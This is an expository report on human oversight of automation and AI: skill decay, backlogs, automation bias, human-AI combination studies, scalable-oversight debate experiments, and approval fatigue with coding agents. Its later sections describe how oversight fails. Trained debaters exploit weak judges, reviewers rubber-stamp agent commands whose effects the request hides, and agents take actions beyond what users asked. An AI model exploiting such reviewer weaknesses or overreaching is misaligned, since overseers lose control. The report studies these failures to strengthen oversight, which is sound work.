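When a checker fails, managers may plan to retrain their staff, but training takes time and skill keeps fading in the meantime. Suppose an organisation needs a skill level of 1, loses 10 percent of its skill per period, and gets no benefit from new training until the fourth period after the failure. If its skill starts at 1, it falls to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729 in the next three periods, below the requirement each time. To still have a skill level of 1 in the third period, the organisation has to start at 1/0.9³, or about 1.372.

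More generally, if a share q of skill survives each period and training starts to add skill in period L, the starting stock must be at least the required skill divided by q^(L − 1). For example, detecting half of all errors at a 5 percent false-alarm rate requires a skill of 2.46 in Gan and Gan's units. With the losses and delay above, the organisation would have to start at about 3.37, which is enough to detect about 60 percent of errors.

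An organisation needs a smaller human reserve if trainees are already due to finish during the outage, if qualified people can come from elsewhere, or if checking by hand keeps the reviewers in practice. It may need no human reserve if it can use a second checker, safely delay the decisions or suspend the service. Those are the only options when people cannot recognise the errors, because a human reserve helps only if training can give people useful evidence, as Gan and Gan assume.

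An organisation can also detect more errors with the same skill by accepting more false alarms. If the organisation with the best checker lets its false-alarm rate rise from 5 to 20 percent during an interruption, it detects 50.6 percent of errors at the start instead of 21.5 percent, and the skill needed to detect 90 percent falls from 8.31 to 4.26. But reviewers would then hold up 200 of every 1,000 sound items instead of 50, and somebody has to deal with each one. Accepting more false alarms makes sense where each causes only a short delay, but not where staff are already struggling with the volume.

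### Fallback skill as an investment

In *Managing the Human Fallback*, Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) ask the related question of how much work a firm should route through a worker who does it less well than the AI. Giving the worker more of the work lowers output now but builds skill for when the AI fails. They measure skill as the share of a standard workload that the worker can complete correctly alone, so their measure includes speed, unlike Gan and Gan's.

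In their model, workers lose skill when the AI does the work for them, and gain it by staying involved and occasionally having to work alone. If the AI fails with probability π, a worker keeps her skill steady when her involvement, on a scale from 0 to 1, equals

γ / (φπ + γ)

where γ is the rate at which skill erodes and φ is the rate at which people learn. With values from one of their illustrations (γ = 0.3 and φ = 0.5), an AI that fails 45 percent of the time requires an involvement of 0.57. If it fails 5 percent of the time, the figure rises to 0.92, in line with Bainbridge's point that the most reliable systems may need the most training. So a more reliable AI makes the fallback less necessary and also more expensive to maintain.

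The two models differ on whether a firm has reason to invest less in fallback skill when the AI gets better at its job but goes down just as often. Singh and colleagues find that this improvement alone gives no such reason, as long as workers cannot leave, because in their model the skill is useful only when the AI is down. Gan and Gan find that it does give a reason, because their reviewers also contribute while the AI checker is working. Gan and Gan's model better fits a loan clerk who reviews the software's recommendations every day, and Singh and colleagues' model better fits one who handles files only during an outage.

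A bank that keeps its clerks in practice may lose them to a rival that did not pay for that practice. Singh and colleagues prove that this risk makes firms invest less in skill when workers care little about how much a job teaches them. When workers care a lot, firms may keep them involved in the work to attract them, but those firms then favour workers who are already nearly as good as the AI. Without competition for workers, a firm would concentrate on its least skilled workers, who are the cheapest to bring up to a useful level.

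This model suits work within manual capacity better than work beyond it. It assumes that workers who are further behind the AI learn faster, which is plausible for a junior programmer. If the model applied to Knight's order router, clerks who can route almost no orders would improve the fastest.

### Backlogs

Neither model includes unfinished work. Suppose a company has to process 1,000 items an hour, and its system fails for five hours. Staff can process 100 an hour by hand, so the backlog grows by 900 an hour and reaches 4,500. The repaired system can process 1,200 an hour, but 1,000 new items arrive every hour, which leaves capacity for only 200 an hour from the backlog. Clearing it takes 22.5 hours, more than four times as long as the outage.

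The clearing time is:

(demand − manual rate) × length of outage ÷ (restored capacity − demand)

Without the manual work, the backlog would be 5,000 items and take 25 hours to clear, so five hours of manual work shorten the recovery by only 2.5 hours. Raising the restored system's capacity from 1,200 to 1,400 items an hour would save more than 11 hours. If the system could handle only 1,000 an hour, the backlog would never clear unless demand fell. But staff can choose which 500 items to process by hand. If 500 of the 5,000 are urgent and staff can identify them, manual work may provide most of what people need from a fallback.

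The delay for one customer is shorter than the time it takes to clear the whole backlog. If the company works through the items in order, an item that arrives just as the system comes back waits 3.75 hours (4,500 divided by 1,200). A firm could still meet a one-day deadline after this outage, but not a promise to answer within minutes.

A backlog of human review can also build up without an outage. *Flow-by-Flow* proposes a cap on inflow, which keeps reviewers from having to rush but does not limit the backlog. If reviewers keep accepting more work than they can do, the delay grows without limit.

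Even when reviewers can keep up on average, some work has to wait because it arrives unevenly. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a standard queueing theory result in which the average wait is proportional to load/(1 − load), where load is the share of capacity in use. This factor is about 5 at a load of 83 percent and 19 at 95 percent. The wait also depends on how much the time per item varies, and AI can increase that variation when errors missed in review come back as long repairs.

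Suppose a person does a task by hand in exactly 60 minutes, and 0.8 tasks arrive per hour on average. With AI, she reviews a draft in 20 minutes, but one draft in twenty later needs ten hours of repair. Her average time per task falls from 60 to 50 minutes. The average wait before she starts on a task rises from 2 hours to about 6.5 by Bartolucci and Vivo's formula, because other tasks wait behind the occasional long repair.

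They also show that when a queue builds up, reviewers trying to minimise total cost should check fewer of the AI's outputs and spend less time on each, because every minute of checking delays everything else. Detection can therefore fall after an outage even if nobody has lost any skill.

### Checking a sample

If people cannot check everything, they can check a sample. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions, 10 of which contain unrelated errors. Reviewers read a random 5 percent and recognise 80 percent of the errors they see. Each error then has a 4 percent chance of discovery (0.05 × 0.8), and the chance of finding at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about one in three. To raise this chance to 95 percent, reviewers would have to read about 3,200 decisions instead of 500.

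Sampling works much better for a fault that affects many decisions in the same way. If a wrong setting spoils 500 of the 10,000 decisions, the sample will include about 25 of them, and the reviewers will catch about 20. But this estimate assumes that each reading is a separate chance to notice the fault. If the reviewers do not know what this kind of error looks like, they may read all 25 and find nothing, and a bigger sample would not help.

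The 80 percent detection rate may also be too high when errors are this rare. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, reported in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people searching images for a target missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, 16 percent when a tenth did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, trained radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible to the same effect, and it is hard to reduce. In the example above, where one decision in a thousand contains an error, if reviewers caught half of the errors they read instead of 80 percent, their chance of finding any would fall from about 34 to 22 percent.

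They would also have to sort through false alarms. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, they would flag about 25 sound decisions in the sample and, on average, fewer than one real error.

Sampling decisions after they take effect cannot prevent harm that happens within seconds. A bank that samples its loan decisions before it pays out can still stop a bad loan, but a broker that samples yesterday's trades cannot undo them, though it may find a fault that would otherwise affect today's. Sampling while the system is running may also be too slow. With the wrong setting above, reviewers would read 25 decisions on average to catch the first error. At one minute each, that would take 25 minutes, by which time Knight's router would have made more than two million trades.

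### What an organisation would have to measure

To use Gan and Gan's model, an organisation has to choose a type of error and test how well its staff detect it with the checker switched off. Like Mitchell and colleagues, it would plant known errors when real ones are too rare, and it would count false alarms as well as misses. But if half of the test items contain errors, staff may detect a much larger share of them than they would at work. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, note that in cancer screening and airport baggage checks, well under 1 percent of cases contain a target. The test items should also resemble the work staff would face in a real failure, which will include unfamiliar cases if the checker fails because the work has changed.

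Testing the same people with the checker switched on shows how much it helps them, and scoring the checker alone shows how much it could help. If it helps less than it could, people are underusing it or relying on the same evidence it uses, though these scores can't show which. A fall in the checker's score on recent work can reveal a failure nobody has noticed.

Measuring how quickly skill fades takes large, repeated tests. With 100 errors and 100 sound items, the standard error for the intermediate organisation's d' squared is about 0.8, while its skill would fall by only 0.37 in a period without practice. A test of this size could show that the organisation is far below a 90 percent target, but it could not detect a single period's decline. Rules that require reactor operators and airline pilots to practise regularly avoid this difficulty because practice is easier to record than skill,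 but a record of practice does not show how much skill it preserves.

The organisation also has to know how long training takes and how long failures last. Uptime doesn't show the length of failures. A checker that fails for one hour a week has about the same uptime as one that fails for two days in a row once a year, but only the second leaves people working without it for days. Gan and Gan also assume that errors are equally common whether or not the checker works. However, a software update that disables the checker may also introduce errors, and an attacker could wait for an outage. In both cases, a minimum standard for detection works better than a policy based on average losses, because it applies to each error however often errors occur.

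To model the backlog, the organisation needs to know how fast work arrives, how fast the staff on shift can do it by hand, how much spare capacity the restored system has, and how long each kind of item can wait. It can get the arrival rate from its logs. To find the manual rate, it has to switch the system off in an exercise and count what people finish, preferably over several hours, since they may not be able to keep up the pace of the first hour.

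## Experiments on supervising tasks that people can do themselves

An experimenter can switch off an automated aid without warning and measure how people cope, which a bank or a power company can rarely risk doing with its own staff. The participants in the experiments below did tasks that people can do without the aid, so if they struggled after the aid failed, or followed its bad advice, the difficulty of the work does not fully explain why.

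### Taking the work back after a failure

Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. When the program failed and people had to navigate for themselves, they decided more slowly. The slower decisions were associated with poor *situation awareness*, meaning they knew less about what was happening and what it implied. People who had kept more control lost less of this awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from actively working through the task to passively watching it, much as Bainbridge had predicted.

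Fully automating one task can also slow people's responses in another task that they still do themselves. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), pilots had to track, monitor and hit targets at the same time, and the computer helped only with the targets. In one condition the computer found the target and released the weapon, while in another it found the target but the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. The pilots responded faster in the monitoring task when they made that decision themselves.

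Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call the general pattern the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder. The more of a task is automated, the better performance is while the automation works and the worse it is when the automation fails. Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment they calculated a rank correlation, which is +1 if performance improved with every increase in automation and −1 if it got worse with every increase. The average was +0.51 for routine performance, across 16 experiments, and −0.34 for doing the task by hand after a breakdown, across nine.

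These averages show the direction and consistency of the effect, but not its size. An experiment could score −1 whether people took two seconds longer to respond or wrecked a simulated plant. The results also varied a good deal. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, a follow-up by Endsley and Kaber with 30 participants and several automation failures, the correlation after a failure was close to zero.

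The trade-off looked much steeper when the automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. For a loan clerk, this would mean going from software that summarises an applicant's finances to software that recommends a refusal. Six of the experiments included this change, and the correlation with manual performance after a failure was −0.90. However, only two of the six measured manual performance after a failure, and members of the meta-analysis team had run both. The finding supports leaving the choice to the clerk where a bank needs her to be able to take over, but it is weak evidence for a general rule.

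It is also unclear how far these findings apply to professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and that the military staff in one of these were working outside their expertise. Only one of the four, an experiment with air traffic controllers, measured how well people did the main task by hand after the automation failed, and it found that the degree of automation made no significant difference.

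Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, analysed an experiment in which licensed nuclear operating crews followed realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator with different amounts of automated help. More automation did not make the crews worse at handling failures, and their situation awareness improved.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the automation in this experiment had never failed. It guided the crews through tests of the plant's pressure relief system, and the "failure" was a valve that would not close. The guidance still worked, so it may well have helped the crews deal with the valve. They also objected that the awareness test asked which readings were important, not what they were, and that eight crews per condition may have been too few to reveal a difference. The crews' own ratings did suggest that they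 felt more out of the loop with more automation.

The first objection is strong, because the crews showed that they could handle a broken plant with a working aid, which is different from losing the aid. But the reply does not supply the missing evidence about professionals, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for real workplaces. The lumberjack effect is fairly well supported for people who have just learned a laboratory task. It is also a reasonable worry for experienced staff, though few experiments have tested it directly in them.

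### Which skills fade

To study skill decay, researchers need people who have worked with automation for years, such as airline pilots, because students who learned a task that morning have had no time to forget it. Gan and Gan cite a 2014 simulator study by Casner and colleagues, which found that pilots who relied on cockpit automation had kept their manual control skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of where the aircraft is and what needs to happen next.

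This fits earlier research, also cited by Gan and Gan, in which unused skills faded faster in tasks that depend on thinking or accuracy than in physical ones. Bainbridge had worried about both kinds of skill. If thinking skills fade faster, the pilots' result is concerning for banks and control rooms, because a loan clerk's work is nearly all thinking. The difference also affects what people should practise, because a pilot who steers by hand while the computer plans the route is mostly exercising the skill that lasts longer.

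Comparing two skills in the same pilots cannot show how good either skill would have been after a career without automation. To find out, researchers would have to assign some pilots to fly by hand for years, or at least follow similar pilots who did.

### Learning a skill with AI help

New staff may never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this with 52 programmers who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio, one of which was to write a timer that keeps counting while other functions run. All of them could search the web, and a randomly chosen half also had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could write a complete and correct solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

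*How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), a summary by Anthropic, the AI company behind the study, reports that the AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group 67 percent. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations, which is large for less than an hour's work. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but this difference could be due to chance. Everyone in the AI group completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

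The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill people would need to find mistakes in AI-written code. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people learned to debug by making mistakes. The median participant without AI ran into three errors and had to resolve them alone, while the median participant with AI ran into one.

They also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had used the assistant:

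| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had the assistant write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Started with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
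| Relied on the assistant to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69 percent, much the same as the group without AI. The 12 in the bottom three rows averaged about 33 percent. This difference doesn't establish that asking for explanations protects learning, because participants chose their own approach and the better programmers may have asked better questions. The groups are also very small. Anthropic draws no causal link between how people used the assistant and what they learned.

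Larger experiments have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. It was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had access to it. The same paper reports trials with 1,222 people in which AI help lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints. In an experiment by Fan and colleagues with 117 people, ChatGPT improved essays but had no detectable effect on what the writers knew afterwards.

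So AI help does not always harm learning, and whether it does plausibly depends on how people use it. To settle this, researchers would have to randomly assign people to ask for either hints or solutions. For a bank, the finding matters most when new recruits replace older clerks, because recruits who have only ever approved the software's recommendations may never have learned to do the work themselves.

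### Noticing bad advice

Even people who have the skill may not use it. According to Gan and Gan, Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of research on automation bias found that experts are prone to it too. A bank therefore cannot assume that its most experienced clerks will catch the software's mistakes.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the largest experiments on professionals. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany. Before that, 528 members of the public played the applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, then received a small loan, which was tripled, and decided how much to pay back. The professionals saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire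 or lend to. They earned more if the applicants they chose had done more sums or paid back more money.

Of the professionals, 460 decided alone. Another 474 saw recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 saw recommendations from a "generic" model that used both. The generic model strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade.

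Participants followed the generic model as readily as the fair one, but they did not follow either very closely. Even when the two applicants' overall grades differed by two steps, participants chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned more by always taking the advice, but people with AI advice earned no more than people without it.

The recommendations still changed whom the professionals chose. When deciding alone, they favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic model, they discriminated against women and Italians.

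Gaudeul and colleagues interpret this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a computer's advice, rather than automation bias. That fits participants' average behavior well, since they rejected much advice that would have earned them money. But they did not single out the discriminatory advice. An auditor who counted overrides would have found many and might have concluded that oversight was working. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the part of the Joint Research Centre that carried out the study, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

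Some artificial features of the experiment may have affected this result. Participants typically earned about €4 to €6, and adding numbers is a poor stand-in for a job. The payments also rewarded choosing productive applicants rather than treating applicants fairly, so participants had little financial reason to resist a discriminatory model that seemed to predict well. Real employers can create the same conflict, though. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two clashed. They also asked for more guidance on when to override the AI.

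Even capable reviewers can struggle when they have too little time. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas and colleagues asked four groups of three experts to check an AI's grading of student tests, a task the experts had previously done themselves. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. These were design workshops rather than a controlled experiment, so they do not establish how many errors such experts would catch.

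### Tested and untested remedies

Telling people to be careful is the easiest remedy, but the evidence for it is poor. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions had not prevented automation bias. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment followed the generic model as much as the fair one, even though they had been warned.

A more demanding remedy is to make reviewers decide before they see the advice. Mitchell and colleagues base this on anchoring, which makes people more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. This explains why the order might matter, but not how many more errors a reviewer would catch at work. The Joint Research Centre's experiment can't show this either, because all the professionals stated which characteristics they preferred before they saw any applicants, and there was no comparison group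 without this step.

Deciding first also takes time. Suppose a clerk needs 5 minutes to review a recommendation and 20 minutes to judge an application from scratch. She can review 96 recommendations in an eight-hour day, but only 19 if she first judges every application herself. If she does this for a random tenth of them, she can review about 68. Her independent decisions would keep her in practice, and if the bank later learned which ones were right, it could use them to measure her unaided detection. This arithmetic doesn't show whether they would also make her more alert on the other nine tenths.

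Planting errors is a good way to measure detection, but less certainly a way to improve it. None of the 18 experiments in the lumberjack meta-analysis gave participants practice with automation failures beforehand, so staff who had rehearsed a failure might do better than those participants did. A fair trial would plant errors for half the staff and then test everyone on kinds of error that nobody had rehearsed. Testing them on the rehearsed kinds might only show that people had learned to recognize those.

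Shen and Tamkin's experiment is the closest thing to a randomised test of regular manual work. The control group did the whole task without AI. They took about two minutes longer than the group with AI, but scored 0.74 standard deviations higher as a result. That is a large benefit for people learning something new. An experienced clerk may not gain as much from a monthly manual shift, since she already knows the work and only has to keep the skill.

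Employers would also have to make sure the practice took place. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 percent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, 25 percent did so despite explicit warnings. The researchers had to change recruitment platforms and check screen recordings.

### From an hour in the laboratory to years at work

Short experiments are best at showing which errors arise quickly. If people lose track of a process or follow bad advice within an hour, years of skill decay cannot be the reason. An employer who blames such mistakes on rusty skills and pays for refresher courses may be addressing the wrong problem. But short experiments show almost nothing about how much skill a person keeps after five years of monitoring an automated process.

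These experiments also make errors far more common than in most jobs. Suppose one decision in a thousand is wrong, and researchers want to compare two ways of supervising. They would need 100,000 decisions per group to include about 100 errors in each. At one minute per decision, each group would take about 1,667 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work for one person. Even then, an increase in detection from 50 to 65 percent would be barely statistically significant. Researchers can save time by planting more errors, but then they are no longer studying rare errors, which people are more likely to miss.

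Real operators may do better or worse than laboratory participants. They know their plant better than students know a task they have just learned, they have colleagues and alarms to help them, and they may care more about the outcome. But they have also had longer to get used to a system that is nearly always right. Nobody can work out the combined effect of these differences from an hour-long session, so laboratory results are not necessarily a best case.

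Gan and Gan propose a longer study that would link records of people's work with repeated tests of how well they detect errors. If an employer also randomly chose which staff did regular manual work, the study could separate the effect of practice from other differences between staff who practice and staff who don't.

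## Experiments on checking work beyond the checker's ability

A loan clerk who judges applicants more accurately than the bank's software can improve its results by overriding it. If the software is more accurate, she will still catch some of its mistakes, but she may overturn more good decisions than bad ones. Many experiments have tested whether overriding helps or hurts on balance by comparing people alone, an AI system alone and the two together.

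### When overrides make results worse

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

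When people were better at the task than the AI, the two together performed 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone. They performed 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone when the AI was better at the task.

One team in the review ran the same experiment on several tasks with an AI that was right 73 percent of the time. People alone identified 81 percent of bird pictures correctly, and with the AI's help they reached 90 percent. When they had to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, and with the AI's help they reached 69 percent, four points below the AI alone. For every hundred hotel reviews, they changed four more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. Showing people the AI's confidence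 or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

This is a good argument against letting people override a better system whenever they disagree with it, but it does not settle whether they should be able to override it at all. The review measures average performance, while a bank may care most about a few enormous errors. A clerk may also have information the software lacks, such as that the applicant's employer closed last week, and then she could be right to override it even if it outperforms her on every ordinary file. Limiting overrides to such cases would probably avoid much of the loss, though this is inferred from the split and the review did not test it.

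More capable AI has not removed the problem. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. But in the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, the pair did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. Pairs did better where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, but those experiments may also have differed in other ways.

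### Helping a weaker judge

Researchers working on *scalable oversight* look for procedures that let people judge the work of systems more capable than they are. The UK government's AI Security Institute defines the problem as correctly rewarding an AI system's intended behaviour when people cannot judge it efficiently. Developers mainly want these procedures for training, where a judge's verdicts determine what the system learns. A grid engineer could also use them to decide whether to accept a single plan.

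One approach splits a hard question into easier ones. The engineer might check separately that total output matches demand, that each line stays within its limit, and that enough reserve power remains. A check can pass a false claim, or the person can carry it out incorrectly, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) bases its guarantees on the rates of both errors. Small error rates add up. If an answer has 20 parts and the engineer wrongly fails a sound part 2 percent of the time, she will reject about a third of entirely sound answers. Splitting also works poorly when the error lies in how the parts fit together.

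One model can criticise another's answer, or two models can *debate* by arguing for opposite answers in front of a judge. Researchers hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. Experimenters usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer that may be wrong.

Early results were encouraging but uneven, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal recount in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). Bowman and colleagues (2022) studied whether non-experts with a model's help could approach expert judgement on difficult questions. By 2024, other teams had found that AI critiques helped people spot flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped judges answer questions about a passage that only the debaters could read. The advantage shrank when judges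 could also read the passage, so some of it came from receiving evidence through the debate rather than from better judgement. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found smaller gains from debate on mathematics, coding and logic, with nothing hidden from the judge.

Elasky and colleagues then studied when a critic helps. AI models acted as judges, deciding whether a stronger model had correctly solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle. Adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and made no detectable difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, and most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong ones.

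In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right from wrong, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the condition plausibly applies to people too. An objection such as "this program fails when the list is empty" helps a reviewer much more if they run the program on an empty list than if they only weigh how convincing the objection sounds.

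Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Across five experiments, 507 participants judged claims about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as "mirror life", after reading arguments by the AI model Claude Opus 4.5. Each question had one true and one false answer. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the general topic, so the group's initial accuracy was close to chance.

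| Judge | What the judge read | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One person | A single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Several people, votes weighted by confidence | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Both gains among people were statistically significant, and so was GPT-5.2's. Claude Sonnet 4's fall could be due to chance. Reading a debate clearly made people more accurate, but they were still wrong more than 40 percent of the time. They were more accurate when they were confident. When they rated their confidence at least 85 out of 100, they were right 75 percent of the time. Only about 28 percent of judgements were that confident, so an organisation that relied on them would need another way to decide the rest.

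These debaters had no special training in winning arguments. Wells and colleagues (2026), cited by Carro and colleagues, trained debaters against a weaker AI judge. Accuracy on mathematical reasoning rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Engels and colleagues (2025) compared several oversight methods, including debate, and found that each succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. A procedure that works with one system may therefore need retesting on a stronger one.

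Newer methods are designed to give the judge less to check. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has the models work together to narrow their disagreement to a few simple points that a weaker judge can verify. For the grid engineer, two long arguments about a plan might be reduced to whether one line would overload at 6 p.m., which she can calculate.

### Work without an answer key

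In all these experiments, the researchers knew the right answer. Some important decisions have no known right answer, at least until years later. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied one such decision, choosing between proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored proposals written by an AI model, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores.

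Before the discussion, researchers from different pairs agreed on the better of two proposals 53 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. After the discussion, agreement rose to 68 percent on choices they felt strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues then kept 92 comparisons where the scores differed by at least two points out of five. They estimated that a human researcher would agree with these verdicts 77 percent of the time. The best AI model they tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, and nearly all the models' results were statistically hard to distinguish from chance.

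So experts predicted other experts' views better than the models did, on cases selected because experts held clear views. Nobody knows how often the preferred proposal would have led to better research. Agreement after discussion is also weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, people who read a debate and then discussed it with one another were right 63 percent of the time before the discussion and 62 percent after. Similarly, the members of a committee reviewing a bank's long-term strategy could agree more after a meeting without becoming more accurate.

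### Too many easy decisions

Debate makes a hard question easier to judge by giving the judge more to read. Each of Carro and colleagues' debates had six turns of up to 100 words. At the maximum length, a debate takes two and a half minutes to read at 240 words a minute, and Knight's router would have made about 225,000 trades in that time. Because debate adds to the time each case takes, it makes it harder for judges to keep up with fast or high-volume processes.

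AI agents often create the reverse problem. Many of their actions, such as deleting a file or sending an email, are simple enough for a person to judge, but there may be hundreds in a day. *Approval fatigue* is the tendency to stop examining requests after approving many of them. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the AI companies Perplexity and Anthropic both identify it as a core weakness of asking users to approve each action.

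Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest such experiment. An outside firm had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which repeatedly asked permission to run commands. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. About 17 percent refused when the command came early in the session, compared with about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands, regardless of how long the session had lasted.

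Anthropic was testing its own product and used the result to justify making the check the default. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so the low rate may overstate how careless people are with their own projects. Anthropic does not report the check's false-alarm rate, so the 89 percent figure alone does not show how well the check distinguishes good commands from bad ones. The decline within a session is harder to attribute to the company's interest, and it fits what users do in ordinary work. Users approve 97 percent of permission requests, though most of those requests are probably harmless. They reject 39 percent of plans when the agent presents a whole plan for review. Reviewing plans may hold people's attention better, though a rejection may only mean that the user wanted something different.

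People did much better in a smaller study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), in which 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of those actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who reviewed each action individually let through 96 of 238 such requests, so they blocked about 60 percent, compared with about 54 percent for an automated reviewer. They had far fewer requests to read than many of Anthropic's testers, and more than a third of the requests were bad, so they had more reason to keep looking. People probably miss more when almost every request is fine, as in the searches for rare targets described earlier.

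Asking less often did not help by itself. A third group in Yan's study first set standing rules, such as "never" or "ask" for spending money. This cut requests from 18 to about 11 per person, but the group blocked only about 40 percent of the unwanted actions. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then usually approved the requests. The reason is unclear because the conditions differed in several ways. Some participants may have approved an extra action because they were happy with it, which Yan counted as a failure.

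Outside experiments, many users stop reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had turned on automatic approval. Another problem was that requests showed the command but not its effect. Approving "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it authorises whatever code that file contains, and even a fully rested reviewer could not tell from the request what that code does. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and skipping reviews under time pressure.

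Better displays have so far had mixed results. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) built one that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. A clear sign of failure helps more. In the experiment mentioned earlier from *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people overseeing a coding agent confidently missed silent defects but readily identified faulty work when a test visibly failed.

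An organisation can therefore make oversight worse by sending people more to review. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion with a model of a reviewer who tires, and Anthropic's detection rates give a rough idea of the size of the effect. If an agent issues 500 commands, ten of them dangerous, a reviewer who sees them all and catches 5 percent of the dangerous ones will stop one about half the time. If a filter passes on only 20 commands, including eight of the dangerous ones, and she catches 17 percent of those, she will stop one or two. She stops roughly three times as many with a twenty-fifth of the work, but this is still a poor safeguard because most of the dangerous commands get through.

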